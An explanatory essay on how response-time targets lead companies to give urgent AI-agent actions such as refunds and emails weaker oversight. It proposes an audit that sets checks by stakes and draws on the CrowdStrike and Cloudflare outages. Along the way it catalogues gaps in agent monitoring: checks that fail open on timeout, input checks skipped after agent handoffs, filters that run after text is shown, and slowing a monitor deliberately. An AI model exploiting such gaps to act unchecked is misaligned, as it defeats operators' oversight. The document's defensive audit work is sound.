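# How time pressure decides which AI actions get weaker oversight, and how to set oversight by stakes instead

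## How waiting time comes to decide which AI actions are checked

Software agents built on large language models now send messages, change files, cancel orders and pay out money. A company that runs such an agent usually checks its actions, some more strictly than others. How long someone will wait for the result can determine which actions get the stricter checks, even if nobody chose waiting time as the criterion.

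An online shop with two AI agents might check its product headings more carefully than its refunds. The first agent handles live chat. When a customer writes that the wrong item arrived, the agent looks up the order, confirms the mistake and refunds the money within the conversation. The only check is a quick rule on the size of the refund. The second agent works overnight, reformatting product descriptions so that the headings match. Another AI model reads every change at length, and an employee approves the batch in the morning.

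The shop is invented, but its chat agent resembles products already on sale. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Amazon Connect Customer aims to fix complex problems now* that Amazon's customer-service agent verifies the order, generates the return address and issues the refund. It passes the case to a human only when the refund exceeds the company's pre-approved limit or the case needs human judgment. The makers of Fin, another support agent, advertise refunds in a single conversation with no human agent involved.

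An *oversight tier* is a class of actions that all get the same kind of check. *Latency* is the time a check adds before an answer or action goes through, and *latency tolerance* is how long a user or process will wait before the delay becomes a problem. *Stakes* are how much harm a wrong action could do, counting how far it reaches and whether anyone can undo it. The shop has two oversight tiers and assigns actions to them by latency tolerance.

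### What a check is, and when it runs

An oversight check is a step in which a fixed rule, a second model or a person examines an AI system's action and can stop, change or correct it. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight broadly, as one or more people deliberately monitoring what the system does and intervening when professional judgment, established criteria or the law calls for it.

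A *blocking check* must finish before the action happens. In an example from OpenAI's developer guide *Guardrails and human review*, a support agent receives a request to cancel an order, the model selects the cancelling function, and the run pauses until someone approves or rejects it. A *parallel check* runs during the action and may finish too late to stop it. An *after-the-fact check* starts once the action is done. For three months, Faas and colleagues followed eight university tutors who did after-the-fact checks by reading logs of conversations between an AI learning assistant and 159 students. The researchers expect after-the-fact checks to become more common because they scale better as agents do more on their own.

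*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) argues that the difference between these kinds of check is whether someone can intervene before the output takes effect. Clock time alone therefore doesn't distinguish them. A reviewer who reads the day's refunds at six in the evening is doing a blocking check if the bank transfers go out at seven, and an after-the-fact check if they went out at noon.

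For some actions, checking late does little harm. In the permission system described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a coding agent's edits to files inside the user's own project skip the model-based check and the delay it adds. The user can review those edits later through version control, which stores earlier states of the files. Checking a refund late is riskier, because a shop that has paid out a wrong one has to ask for the money back.

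Checks also differ in how often they are right. Suppose an agent drafts 1,000 messages to customers, and 20 of them contain another customer's personal data. A simple rule that searches for account numbers stops 12 of the 20. Its *recall*, the share of harmful actions that a check catches, is 60 percent, and the 8 messages it misses are *false negatives*. The rule also stops 49 of the 980 harmless messages, a *false-positive rate* of 5 percent. A slower check by a second model might stop 18 of the 20 harmful messages and 10 of the harmless ones, for a recall of 90 percent and a false-positive rate of about 1 percent.

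In that example the slower check is better on both counts, but a real one can be better on one and worse on the other. Anthropic's system is a *two-stage check*, in which a fast yes-or-no filter checks every action that reaches it and a slower reasoning step rechecks only what the filter flagged. On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's own staff, the fast filter alone wrongly blocked 8.5 percent of harmless actions, and adding the slow stage cut this to 0.4 percent. But on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user authorized, the filter alone missed 6.6 percent and the full system missed 17 percent. These miss rates are rough because the sample is small, but the increase is plausible. Anthropic tuned the fast filter to block when in doubt, and the slow stage releases some of what the filter caught, including a few actions it should have held.

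A team that drops the slow stage to save time need not lose recall. It could keep the oversensitive filter and stop roughly one harmless action in twelve. But in a live chat, each of those stops refuses a customer's legitimate request, and the easy remedy is to loosen the filter, which lowers recall.

### From a response-time target to an oversight tier

Checks on urgent actions can start to get lighter because of a response-time target. Splunk's *Implementing AI Guardrails*, a software vendor's guide, tells engineers that checks must finish within 50 to 200 milliseconds and stay invisible to the user. This range fits older research on how people experience computer delays. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026) summarizes that research: a delay of about 0.1 seconds feels immediate, 1 second preserves a train of thought,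 and after 10 seconds attention drifts.

Next, the heavy check turns out not to fit. *SARC* (2026), which proposes a framework for building constraints into agents, breaks down the time that one step of an agent's work takes. In simplified form:

$$\ell_{\text{step}} = \ell_{\text{model}} + \ell_{\text{tool}} + \ell_{\text{checks}}$$

A call to a strong model takes tens of seconds, and the tool call (the action itself) takes from under a second to several seconds. Checking the action against a table of rules takes microseconds to a few milliseconds, and a check that first has to retrieve information takes tens of milliseconds, so both fit within 200 milliseconds. A check that needs another language-model call doubles the latency of the step, and a human reviewer will usually take longer.

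Given these figures, the 200-millisecond budget also looks odd for agents. If the model already takes twenty seconds per step, a one-second check makes the wait 5% longer. The budget suits a service that replies almost at once, but a team that applies it to a slow agent rules out checks that users might hardly notice.

With the heavy check ruled out, the team makes the check lighter for live traffic or moves it later. *Latency and deployment modes*, from the manual for Inter-Agent Guard, a small tool that screens messages between agents, recommends doing both. Where an inspection of about one second is too slow, it advises developers to run only the simple rules live and send the heavier machine-learning scoring to a queue, which can quarantine a message or alert someone if the risk is high. OpenAI's guide does mention risk, recommending a blocking check where starting the agent would be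 too expensive or risky, and a parallel one where lower latency matters more than avoiding wasted work. However, in OpenAI's software kit for agents, checks on user input run in parallel by default.

Live traffic now has a lighter tier of checks, and nobody goes back to list what the requests in that tier can do. The overnight jobs keep the full check because no user is waiting on them, so no user complains. This is how the formatting agent in the invented shop got its second model and its morning reviewer, even though nobody judged headings to be dangerous.

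Measures of success can also encourage fewer human checks. Wheatley reports that Amazon's new evaluation tools help companies find agents that force too many handoffs to humans. Companies can easily count handoffs as they happen, but they may not discover a wrongly paid refund until weeks later, if ever.

The evidence comes from manuals, a research framework and product news. It shows that vendors recommend each of the steps, but not how many companies have ended up with tiers like the shop's.

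### Where the practice goes wrong, and where it does no harm

Setting stakes against latency tolerance gives four combinations. The table shows what each one gets when waiting time alone decides.

| | Cannot wait: light check | Can wait: heavy check |
|---|---|---|
| **High stakes** | Changing a supplier's bank details during a live chat. *Too little checking* | Deleting old customer records overnight. *About right* |
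| **Low stakes** | Telling a customer where a parcel is. *About right* | Reformatting product descriptions overnight. *Too much checking* |

Only two of the four cells are wrong. The bank details get too little checking, which allows harm, and the formatting gets too much, which wastes money and reviewers' attention. The second fault is less serious, but it matters because people who approve harmless things all day stop looking closely. Users of Anthropic's coding agent accepted 93 percent of the permission prompts they saw, and Anthropic calls the resulting inattention approval fatigue.

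Time management uses a similar grid to sort a person's tasks by urgency and importance. In *The Mere Urgency Effect*, Zhu (2018) studied how people choose between urgent tasks with short deadlines and important ones with larger payoffs. GovExec (2018) reports Zhu's view that two of the four quadrants need little attention, because people readily put off tasks that are neither urgent nor important and promptly do those that are both. In oversight, the problems arise in exactly those two quadrants. Urgency draws a person's effort to a task, but under a response-time target it reduces the checking an AI action gets, which leaves urgent and important actions exposed.

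Some companies may have no urgent actions with high stakes, though. If a support agent can only report the status of orders, all its urgent requests are minor, and sorting by waiting time puts them in the same tier as sorting by stakes would. Such a company has little to fix beyond some overnight checks that cost more than they need to.

That can change even if the checks stay the same. Wheatley says Amazon's agents were already good at simple matters such as order status, but a return or an insurance claim needed a human and often put the customer on hold. The new release is meant to end those delays, so it lets the agent handle refunds during the live conversation. Amazon pairs this with the refund limit, which is a coarse rule about stakes because a cap on each payment would not catch a thousand small wrong ones. A company that added refunds to its chat agent without such a limit would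 have put a high-stakes action into its lightest tier of oversight through an ordinary product update.

### Three reasons for not waiting

Situations that "cannot wait" have little in common apart from a short deadline. They differ in what is lost for each second an action is held.

In a true emergency, the delay itself does harm. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that brakes by itself to avoid a collision, too fast for any person to step in. People can still control it by setting the sensitivity and trigger distances in advance. The stakes of the action concern the harm from braking wrongly, which is separate from the harm from braking late. Real emergencies are hard because both harms can be large at once.

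In an interactive request, someone is waiting at a screen and delay annoys them, though measurements of how much vary. Tan and colleagues had 240 people do writing and advice tasks with an AI assistant that began its answers after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. People who waited 2 seconds rated the answers' thoughtfulness at 5.76 on a seven-point scale, compared with 6.09 and 6.11 for those who waited longer. Of the 140 who noticed a delay and described its effect, only 7 percent called it frustrating, anxiety-inducing or disruptive, and about 45 percent reported little or no effect. These were paid participants doing set tasks, and they may not react to delay as a customer seeking a refund would.

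People seem to tolerate delays less in spoken conversation. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025), 31 of 54 participants preferred the virtual agent that replied after 1.5 seconds, and 33 disliked the one that took 6.5 seconds. Chance would have given 18 in each case. The two experiments suggest that users would probably tolerate a check of several seconds on a typed refund request, but might not on a voice call.

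Sometimes a delay wouldn't harm or even annoy anyone, and a business simply prefers speed. It may want a smoother product than its competitor's, or more work from the same system in an hour. OpenAI's *Fast mode* offers responses up to 2.5 times faster, at twice the standard rate for the model GPT-5.6 Sol, and a developer can switch it on for one request or for a whole project. OpenAI also sells a slower, cheaper service for lower-priority work. These settings affect speed and price, not oversight. But a company that uses them has already sorted its requests by how long they can wait, and it still has to sort them by possible harm.

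Laws can also impose deadlines. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) reports that from 1 January 2027, when a customer asks for a human, companies with revenue above $500 million must provide one within 15 minutes or schedule a callback. Each violation can cost a company up to $5,000. The deadline applies to reaching a person, not to issuing a refund, and 15 minutes is ample time for any of the automatic checks described above, though the deadline may feel like an emergency inside a company.

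A braking car, an impatient customer and a sales target can all appear in the software as requests with a short time limit. If the system records only the limit, all three qualify equally for a lighter check.

AWS, Amazon's cloud division, advises developers to sort agent actions by their impact and whether they can be reversed. The three categories are actions the agent may take alone, actions it must notify someone about, and actions that need approval. Waiting time plays no part in this classification. The question is whether stakes alone should set the oversight tier, with how long an action can wait determining only how the check is done, or whether the harm from delay justifies a lighter check for some actions even when a mistake would be serious.

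## Finding the routes where a check is skipped or comes too late

A team can find out whether waiting time has determined its oversight tiers by tracing every route from a request to an action. One agent usually has several routes. A refund might start from a typed chat, a phone call or a nightly job that clears old complaints, and each can have different checks. A *quick route* is any route with fewer or lighter checks so that requests finish sooner.

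The audit has six steps:

1. List the routes. Start from the actions, meaning every tool the agent can call, and work back to whatever can trigger each one. A list that starts from the product's visible features is likely to leave out scheduled jobs and agents that other agents call.
2. For each route, write down which check runs, or "none".
3. Record when the check finishes relative to the action.
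4. Record what happens if the check crashes or runs out of time, and in particular whether the action still goes ahead.
5. Record what sends a request down the route. It may be a vendor's default, a setting that a developer changed, a user's choice or a time limit that ran out.
6. Mark every route that speed selected. It helps to ask whether the action would get the same check if nobody were waiting for it.

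Engineers can read most of this from code and configuration files, but they have to measure the timing and test what happens on failure. A route marked for speed isn't necessarily at fault. For example, Claude Code's edits to project files skip a check partly to save time, but the user can undo them.

### Text that reaches the screen before the filter

Chat products usually *stream* their answers, showing each word or piece of a word (a *token*) as the model produces it. But a content filter needs a whole passage to check, so the service must either hold back each passage until the check finishes or show the passage first and filter it afterwards.

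Microsoft's *Content streaming*, a manual page for its Azure cloud service, describes a default setting that holds text until it has been checked, and an alternative, the Asynchronous Filter, that sends text to the user at once. With the asynchronous filter, the signal that something broke the rules follows within about 1,000 characters (roughly 170 English words) of the offending passage. Microsoft recommends the default for uses such as customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries, and the asynchronous filter for uses such as internal developer tools, where low latency is critical and the application can remove text it has already shown. Text that the filter flags late as copyrighted may fall outside Microsoft's copyright commitment to its customers.

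Access to this quick route has widened. Zarfati (2023), in *Announcing new AI Safety & Responsible AI features in Azure OpenAI Service*, wrote that only approved, trusted customers could use it, because some harmful text might get through. By April 2026, any customer could turn it on if the person doing so had permission to change filtering policies.

Some developers may turn on the asynchronous filter for speed alone. *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a troubleshooting page for the AI SDK programming toolkit, cites users' reports that switching the filter from Default to Asynchronous Filter fixes text that arrives slowly and in big chunks. The switch also moves the safety check to after the text is displayed.

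Amazon's Bedrock service offers the same choice and also holds text by default, according to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*. In asynchronous mode, Bedrock sends each piece of the answer immediately and blocks later pieces once it finds a violation. AWS warns that this mode cannot mask sensitive information. Masking, which replaces details such as phone numbers with placeholders, has to happen before the text is sent, so a company that relies on it loses that protection when it turns on asynchronous mode. Both modes were still available in 2026, according to AWS's *GuardrailStreamConfiguration* (2026).

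OpenAI publishes a library of ready-made checks called *guardrails*. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* explains that, by default, every check finishes before any output is shown, and it recommends this where compliance is critical. With streaming on, the output checks run while the user reads, and OpenAI acknowledges that offending content may briefly appear. It recommends streaming for low-risk applications that are sensitive to delay, so sensitivity to delay alone isn't enough.

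Streaming is off by default in NVIDIA's toolkit. Once developers enable it, the default in NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration* is to send the user each chunk of 200 tokens before checking it. This appeals to developers because users see the answer sooner. In NVIDIA's *Working with Streaming Output*, the first words appeared after 0.55 seconds on average with these settings, against 3.68 seconds without streaming. But this comparison overstates the delay from checking first, because without streaming the user waits for the entire answer. NVIDIA also lets developers check each chunk before releasing it, which delays the first words only by the time one check takes.

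OpenAI sometimes imposes the slower route itself. When it suspects a user of breaking its policies, it may hold back a streamed response until extra checks finish. In *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, OpenAI also tells users that such checks make some answers in those fields take longer. Users are waiting for a response in these cases too, so a low tolerance for delay doesn't by itself rule out a blocking check.

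### An email that leaves before the verdict

The effects of a late check are harder to undo when an AI takes actions than when it only produces text. In OpenAI's Agents SDK, a software kit, checks on user input run in parallel with the agent by default. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails*, the agent may therefore have already run tools by the time a check rejects the request. This was still the default in August 2026, when the security company Arcjet described it, and the blocking example in OpenAI's current guide still has to turn the parallel setting off.

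Suppose someone asks a support agent to email a customer's order history to a new address. With invented numbers, the agent and the check both start at 0 milliseconds, the agent sends the email at 500 ms, and the check rejects the request at 800 ms:

$$t_{\text{verdict}} - t_{\text{action}} = 800 - 500 = 300 \text{ ms}$$

The verdict is correct but arrives 300 ms after the email was sent. It still has some value, because the software then halts the run. If the agent had been sending one email every 500 ms, the halt would have stopped the second, due at 1,000 ms.

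A blocking check would hold the agent until 800 ms, so a harmless email would leave at 1,300 ms. If the agent and the check start together and only the email is held for the verdict, the harmless email leaves at 800 ms, a delay of 300 ms instead of 800. The developer has to build the emailing tool to wait for the verdict.

When an agent runs on a slow model, a parallel check often finishes before the agent acts. *SARC* reports that a call to a strong model takes tens of seconds, so an 800 ms check would finish long before the action. But if the check also calls a strong model, either can finish first. Switching to a faster model can also let the agent act before the check finishes, even if the check hasn't changed. The team therefore has to measure the timing again whenever it changes models.

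Anyone looking for late checks should examine the slowest ones as well as the average time. Suppose an agent sends each email after 500 ms, whether or not its check has finished. If 99 checks in 100 take 400 ms and the other takes 800 ms, the average is 404 ms, which is under 500 ms. But if the agent sends 20,000 emails a month, 200 of them go out before their checks finish.

### Why 300 milliseconds can matter a little or a lot

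If a check flags an insult 300 ms after it appears in a streamed answer, the application can still replace it with a notice before most readers finish the sentence. But if the check flags a payment to a stranger 300 ms after a shop's agent has made a final bank transfer, the shop can only ask the stranger to return the money. Shortening the delay to 50 ms would make the insult even less noticeable but wouldn't help with the payment, because the check would still finish after the transfer.

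Readers who have seen a password or someone's diagnosis still know it after the text is withdrawn, and 1,000 characters can hold plenty of private information. The text may also go to another program, which can act on the first lines before the withdrawal arrives. An auditor should therefore find out who or what receives a stream before treating a late check on it as harmless.

Vendors' defaults don't follow this difference. By default, Microsoft and AWS hold streamed text until the filter has read it, and OpenAI's library shows the answer, unstreamed, only after every check has finished, even though the application could often take the text back. But OpenAI's Agents SDK, by default, lets an agent start work, and possibly make a payment, before the check on the request has finished. The SDK also offers human approvals and checks that block a particular tool, but developers have to add them.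 A team that keeps all the defaults may therefore have stricter timing for checks on text than for checks on payments.

### When no answer counts as approval

A blocking check can also let a harmful action through if the system treats a missing answer as approval. Engineers say such a check *fails open*, while one that stops the action when no answer comes *fails closed*.

Customers of Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building company agents, can connect an outside security service that the agent consults before every tool call. By default, if the service gives no decision within one second, the agent "assumes approval and continues", according to Microsoft's announcement of the feature. In Microsoft's example for developers, the service blocks an email addressed to a customer, with a hidden copy to a hacker's address. If the service took 1.1 seconds to decide, the email would go to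 both addresses.

Administrators can choose to block instead. Microsoft describes that setting as covering both errors and late answers, but it tells developers that a late answer counts as "allow". Pangea, a security vendor whose product connects to Copilot Studio, says the administrator's setting applies after the one-second limit passes. A team can check its own agents by connecting a test service that waits two seconds before answering "block" and seeing whether the tool runs.

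Azure's content filter also fails open. If the filter is down or too slow, Microsoft completes the request without it. The response still carries the usual success code, and the only sign is the error message "The contents are not filtered" inside it. A program that checks only the code will treat the answer as normal, so the team should count how often that message appears in its logs.

In OpenAI's library, a check can fail on every request, and OpenAI's *Quickstart* gives the example of an invalid model name. By default the system carries on as if the check had found nothing, so a single typing error could disable a check until somebody notices. OpenAI calls this default "fail-safe" and the stricter option "fail-secure", which may mislead a reader who expects a fail-safe check to stop the request. In NVIDIA's *Executing Input and Output Rails in Parallel*, "parallel" means that several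 checks run at once to save time. It doesn't imply that the agent acts while they run.

If every check fails closed, an outage at one security vendor stops all of a company's agents, including those that only tell customers where their parcels are. Failing open seems better for parcel-status agents. But for authorized cybersecurity work, where an agent might attack the wrong machine, OpenAI recommends failing closed if the review times out or becomes unavailable.

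A low average failure rate also understates the risk of failing open, because checks tend to time out when a system is busy. A security service that answers in 300 ms on a quiet morning might need more than a second during a sale, when the agent is also sending the most emails. An attacker might also slow the service on purpose. Copilot Studio sends it the recent chat history, so very long messages could give it more to process.

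### Voice calls

An application cannot take back speech, but speech is slow enough to give a check some time. For live voice agents, OpenAI supports only checks on the agent's output, and by default they run each time the reply grows by 100 characters. Saying that much aloud takes six or seven seconds, but the model writes it far faster, so the check can usually catch a violation before the user hears it, according to OpenAI's *음성 에이전트 구축*, the Korean edition of its guide to building voice agents. Developers can lengthen the interval or run the check only at the end of the reply, but either change leaves less time to catch a violation.

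ElevenLabs, which sells voice agents, says that in its streaming mode a caller may hear a little audio, often less than half a second, before a block ends the call. Its blocking mode typically adds 200 to 500 ms before the agent replies. Streaming is the default for checks that its customers write themselves. Many callers would probably accept an extra half-second if the agent was otherwise quick, judging by the virtual-agent experiment.

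All of these checks examine what the agent says. If a caller talks the agent into a refund, the agent's reply may still be polite and pass the check. OpenAI's voice agents support only output checks, so a developer who wants to screen the caller's request has to add that separately. LiteLLM's *Realtime API Guardrails* shows one way to do this, using software between the caller and the model that examines each transcribed turn before the model responds.

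### Routes that the checks do not cover

Some actions go unchecked for reasons unrelated to speed. In OpenAI's Agents SDK, checks on input run only for the first agent in a chain. If a reception agent passes a customer to a refund agent, the refund agent's input check never runs. Checks on output run only for the agent that gives the final answer. They also run after any tools have finished, so they can block the answer's text but not a payment that a tool has already made.

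Tool checks run before each call, but only for tools the developer has defined as functions. They don't run for OpenAI's built-in tools for controlling a computer, running system commands and changing files. A team that sees "tool guardrails" in its configuration might wrongly assume they cover an agent's most powerful tools.

Copilot Studio has similar gaps. Microsoft skips the outside security service for "classic" agents, which don't use a generative model to choose their tools. Pangea adds that the service can only allow or block a call, not edit it. A customer's rule to remove card numbers from outgoing messages therefore only reports the number and lets the message through, so it gives no protection, as with masking on Bedrock.

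An auditor should leave the speed mark off such routes but keep them on the list.

### An audit filled in

Vendors' documentation shows which settings exist and which are the defaults, but not how many customers use each one, or for what. Microsoft's asynchronous filter might run mostly in programmers' internal tools, as Microsoft recommends, or mostly in public chatbots whose developers wanted text to appear smoothly. But a company can count the requests on each of its own routes.

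The table below shows an audit of the support agent at the invented online shop, which has since added email, a phone line, a second agent for deliveries and a nightly job. The timings are invented, and many of the settings are based on those of the products described above.

| Route | Check | When it finishes | If the check is late or fails | What sends requests here | Chosen by speed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
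| Typed question to answer on screen | Content filter, asynchronous | Up to 1,000 characters after display | Answer stays up, unfiltered | A developer changed the setting to cure jerky text | Yes |
| Typed request to refund of up to $100 | Rule on the amount; parallel check of the message by a model | Rule: before payment. Model: 300 ms after | Payment goes | The software kit's default | Yes |
| Typed request to refund above $100 | Approval by an employee | Before payment | Payment waits | The amount | No |
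| Email, security service answers within 1 second | Security service | Before sending | Moves to the next row | Normal load | No |
| Email, security service takes longer | None in effect | After sending | Email goes | The time limit runs out on busy days | Yes |
| Phone request to refund of up to $100 | Rule on the amount; check of the spoken reply | Rule: before payment. The other check ignores the refund | Refund goes | The shop left out a check of the request to keep replies quick | Yes |
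| Handover to the delivery agent, which changes an address | None; its input check never runs | Never | Address changes | The first agent passes on the case | No |
| Nightly job that labels old chats by topic | A second model reads everything; an employee approves | Before the labels take effect | Labels wait | The scheduler | Yes: the check is heavy because the job can wait |

The shop should look first at the small refunds and the late emails, because their checks can finish after an action the shop can't undo. A late filter is acceptable for most typed answers once the shop has built a way to remove them from the screen. The nightly labels are checked more than they need to be, and moving the employee who approves them to other work would do little harm. The address change isn't marked as quick, so an audit that listed only the quick routes would have missed it, even though a wrong change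 could send a parcel to a thief.

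## Seeing what the quick route carries: urgent security updates

An audit like the shop's shows where checks are weak. To judge whether that matters, the team has to consider how much harm the worst item on each quick route could do. The typical item is a poor guide because most items on these routes are harmless.

Computer security offers large-scale evidence. Security companies need to respond to attackers fast, so they built quick routes for urgent updates, with lighter safeguards than ordinary software gets. CrowdStrike and Cloudflare have published detailed accounts of what happened when a faulty update took the quick route.

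### CrowdStrike: a data file that crashed computers

CrowdStrike sells a security product called Falcon. Its *sensor* runs on each of a customer's computers and monitors it for signs of attack. Part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where one error can crash the whole computer.

CrowdStrike updates the sensor in two ways. It releases new versions of the software, and between versions it sends out small files that describe suspicious behavior for the sensor to look for. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), these files are meant to respond to changing threats "at operational speed". Before July 2024, CrowdStrike treated the two kinds of update very differently.

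| | Full software release | Threat-content update |
|---|---|---|
| **Contents** | Program code, including AI models | Configuration data: patterns to match |
| **Testing** | Automated, manual, performance and stress tests | An automatic validator, plus one stress test for each new template |
| **Rollout** | CrowdStrike's own staff, then early adopters, then everyone | No stages |
| **Customer's choice** | Latest version, or one or two versions older | No equivalent choice |

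A bad threat content file could crash a computer just as bad code could, because software in the kernel read it. The lighter treatment still had some logic to it. As CrowdStrike pointed out, threat content is neither code nor a kernel driver, and a list of patterns looks less dangerous than a new program.

On 19 July 2024, at 04:09 UTC, CrowdStrike released such a file. The company's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch. The template for this type of file had 21 fields, but the sensor supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Nobody noticed for months, because the tests and all the earlier files had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the 21st field. The new file had a real pattern there, and it passed validation because the validator had also been built for 21 values. The sensor then tried to read a value that didn't exist, and Windows crashed.

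CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then it had brought down more than 8.5 million Windows machines, according to The Stack, a technology news site. Withdrawing the file didn't fix computers that had already crashed, and it was 29 July before CrowdStrike reported that the number of working sensors was back to about 99 percent of its earlier level.

Nothing in CrowdStrike's account suggests that this file was urgent. The company released it "as part of regular operations", to gather data on possible new attack techniques. Holding it for a day would probably have meant losing a day of data. It got light checks because it belonged to a class that included some urgent files.

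### Staged rollout

CrowdStrike corrected the miscount, fixed the validator and added tests that put a real pattern in every field. It also adopted *staged rollout* for threat content, which means a new file goes first to a small test group, called a canary, and then to successively larger groups only if nothing breaks. CrowdStrike pauses at each group to collect data and can withdraw the file at any point. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) lists the extra stages as finished by 6 August, less than three weeks after the crash. Customers can also now choose where and when these files arrive.

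A staged rollout is an after-the-fact check for the first group, because their machines already have the file when the results come in, and a blocking check for everyone else.

Suppose the first group had been 1 percent of the machines that crashed:

$$0.01 \times 8{,}500{,}000 = 85{,}000 \text{ machines}$$

That is still a serious incident, but a hundredth of the size. If the update went to 1, then 10, then 100 percent of machines, with an hour's pause after each of the first two stages, the last machines would get their protection two hours late. An hour would have been more than enough to expose the July fault, because the sensor tried to read the missing value the next time Windows reported that programs were exchanging data.

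Staging can miss faults that take weeks to appear or that affect only an unusual setup absent from the first group. It also doesn't protect the first group, so it suits actions where a company can tolerate the first few mistakes.

Even so, staging may have been a better remedy here than more testing, because it limits how far a fault spreads even when every test has missed it. The miscount entered the sensor in February 2024 with version 7.11. That version went through the full release procedure, and none of the tests caught the error.

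### Cloudflare: the whole network within seconds

Cloudflare runs a network that carries web traffic to its customers' sites. One of its services scores how likely each request is to come from an automated program, or bot. The scoring model depends on a file that lists the traits it should consider. Cloudflare rebuilds this file every five minutes and sends it to every machine on the network because attackers change tactics quickly (Cloudflare, 2025).

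On 18 November 2025, a change to a database's permissions caused duplicate entries in the file, which normally lists about 60 traits. The duplicates took the total past 200, the limit for the software on the network's machines, and the software failed. Visitors to customers' sites saw error pages. ThousandEyes (2025), a network-monitoring service, listed X, OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies affected. Most traffic was flowing again after about three hours, but some services took more than five and a half hours to recover. Cloudflare called the outage its worst since 2019.

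A simple check of the file's size before delivery could have stopped it. Cloudflare had trusted the file because its own systems produced it. Afterwards, the company promised to check such files as strictly as data from users and to add more switches for turning off a feature across the whole network at once.

Cloudflare's engineers were changing the database gradually, one part at a time, but the file built from it went everywhere. Someone who audited only the database change would have seen a well-managed rollout. An auditor therefore has to follow a change to whatever it feeds, including any quick route further along.

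The gradual change even made the fault harder to find. Only the updated parts of the database produced bad files, so good and bad ones alternated, and the network kept recovering and failing. The engineers suspected an attack. They stopped the bad files at 14:24, almost three hours after the first errors.

Cloudflare had another outage on 5 December. That week, the makers of React, a widely used toolkit for building websites, had disclosed a flaw that let outsiders run code on a server without logging in. They rated its severity 10.0, the maximum (TechInformed, 2025). Cloudflare's firewall inspects requests for attacks that exploit flaws like this. To protect more customers, the engineers raised the amount of each request it could hold for inspection from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte. They rolled out this change gradually.

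An internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size. Nobody needed the tool at that moment, so the engineers turned it off using a system that reaches every server within seconds. According to Cloudflare (2025), this triggered a bug that had gone unnoticed for years, and websites accounting for about 28 percent of Cloudflare's web traffic went down for 25 minutes.

So the urgent change went through the careful route, while the housekeeping went through the quick one. By Cloudflare's account, the tool had no effect on customer traffic, so it could have stayed broken for a day without harming customers. The engineers followed the standard procedure and used a killswitch, which was built to disable a misbehaving rule quickly and worked just as fast when the change wasn't urgent.

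Cloudflare had begun work on gradual releases for configuration changes after the November outage but hadn't finished. It now froze all changes to its network until better safeguards were in place. It planned to give data for rapid threat response the same health checks and quick reversal as software. If a configuration file was corrupt, the servers would return to a version known to work or let traffic through without scoring it. Letting traffic through seems reasonable when only bot scores are missing, because the customer gets some unwanted bots instead of an outage.

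In May 2026, Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) announced that the program was complete and included a new tool, Snapstone, for safer configuration changes. Cloudflare (2026) traced an outage on 20 February to one of the program's own repairs, a change that automated a manual task.

### The updates that nobody wrote up

Companies publish reports like these after something breaks. CrowdStrike had sent out four earlier files of the same type without trouble, and Cloudflare had used its killswitch several times to bring incidents under control. Readers know about those successes only because a later failure led to a report.

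This makes it hard to judge how often a quick route fails. Cloudflare's network receives a bot file every five minutes, or about 105,000 a year. If one of them starts a major outage, the failure rate is about 0.001 percent. An engineer who looked only at that rate would call the route very safe, even though it caused the worst outage in six years.

The reports also don't count the attacks that quick updates stopped, so they can't show whether the speed was worth the harm it caused. They don't show that slower routes fail less often either, and CrowdStrike's miscount shows that slower routes fail too. The companies' claims about their remedies deserve some caution, because the companies have customers to reassure. Cloudflare wrote only that it believed its unfinished safeguards would have helped on 5 December.

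A single well-documented case is enough, though, to show the worst thing a quick route can carry. In July 2024, a file of patterns sent out by CrowdStrike brought down millions of computers. Before then, someone at the company could have argued that such a file was too simple to do that. A company that also wants to know how often its quick routes fail has to log everything sent through them, including the items that cause no problems.

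### PHP: when waiting is dangerous too

About 70 percent of websites use the programming language PHP. On 21 October 2026, its maintainers released emergency fixes for two flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in.

Caution had already caused a long delay. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) says that a developer found the first signs of one flaw in 2024. Both flaws lay in parts of PHP that nearly every request uses, so a bad fix could have broken websites everywhere. The security team had several candidate fixes, each with drawbacks, and needed consensus to choose one. Its members feared choosing wrongly, and the work stalled and restarted for months. The Foundation, a nonprofit that funds PHP's development, called this a structural failure.

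At that stage nobody knew how to turn the flaw into an attack. On 11 August 2026, a researcher at the security firm Calif reported a working method, and the fix became the Foundation's top priority. The fix still took ten weeks. That delay was acceptable as long as attackers didn't know about the flaw, but InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempted attack four days before the release. On 20 October, two days before the planned release date, the flaws' identification numbers began to circulate online. The maintainers released the fixes the next day.

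The leak therefore took only a day off the maintainers' schedule. Most of the time pressure fell on website operators, who had to decide at once whether to install a fix they hadn't tested. Tsai (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, collected advice from that day, including a PHP developer's warning that only upgrading would work. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reported that companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline. The sites were unavailable for a while, but attackers couldn't reach them and the operators didn't have to install an untested fix.

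SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* describes the attacks as of 26 October, five days after the release. One research laboratory had recorded more than 50,000 attack requests from over 600 addresses. Another researcher had recorded 35 successful break-ins, all on decoy servers he had deliberately made easy to attack. Nobody had publicly confirmed a successful attack on a real organization. Judging by these figures, an operator who delayed the fix by a day to test it would probably have come to no harm.

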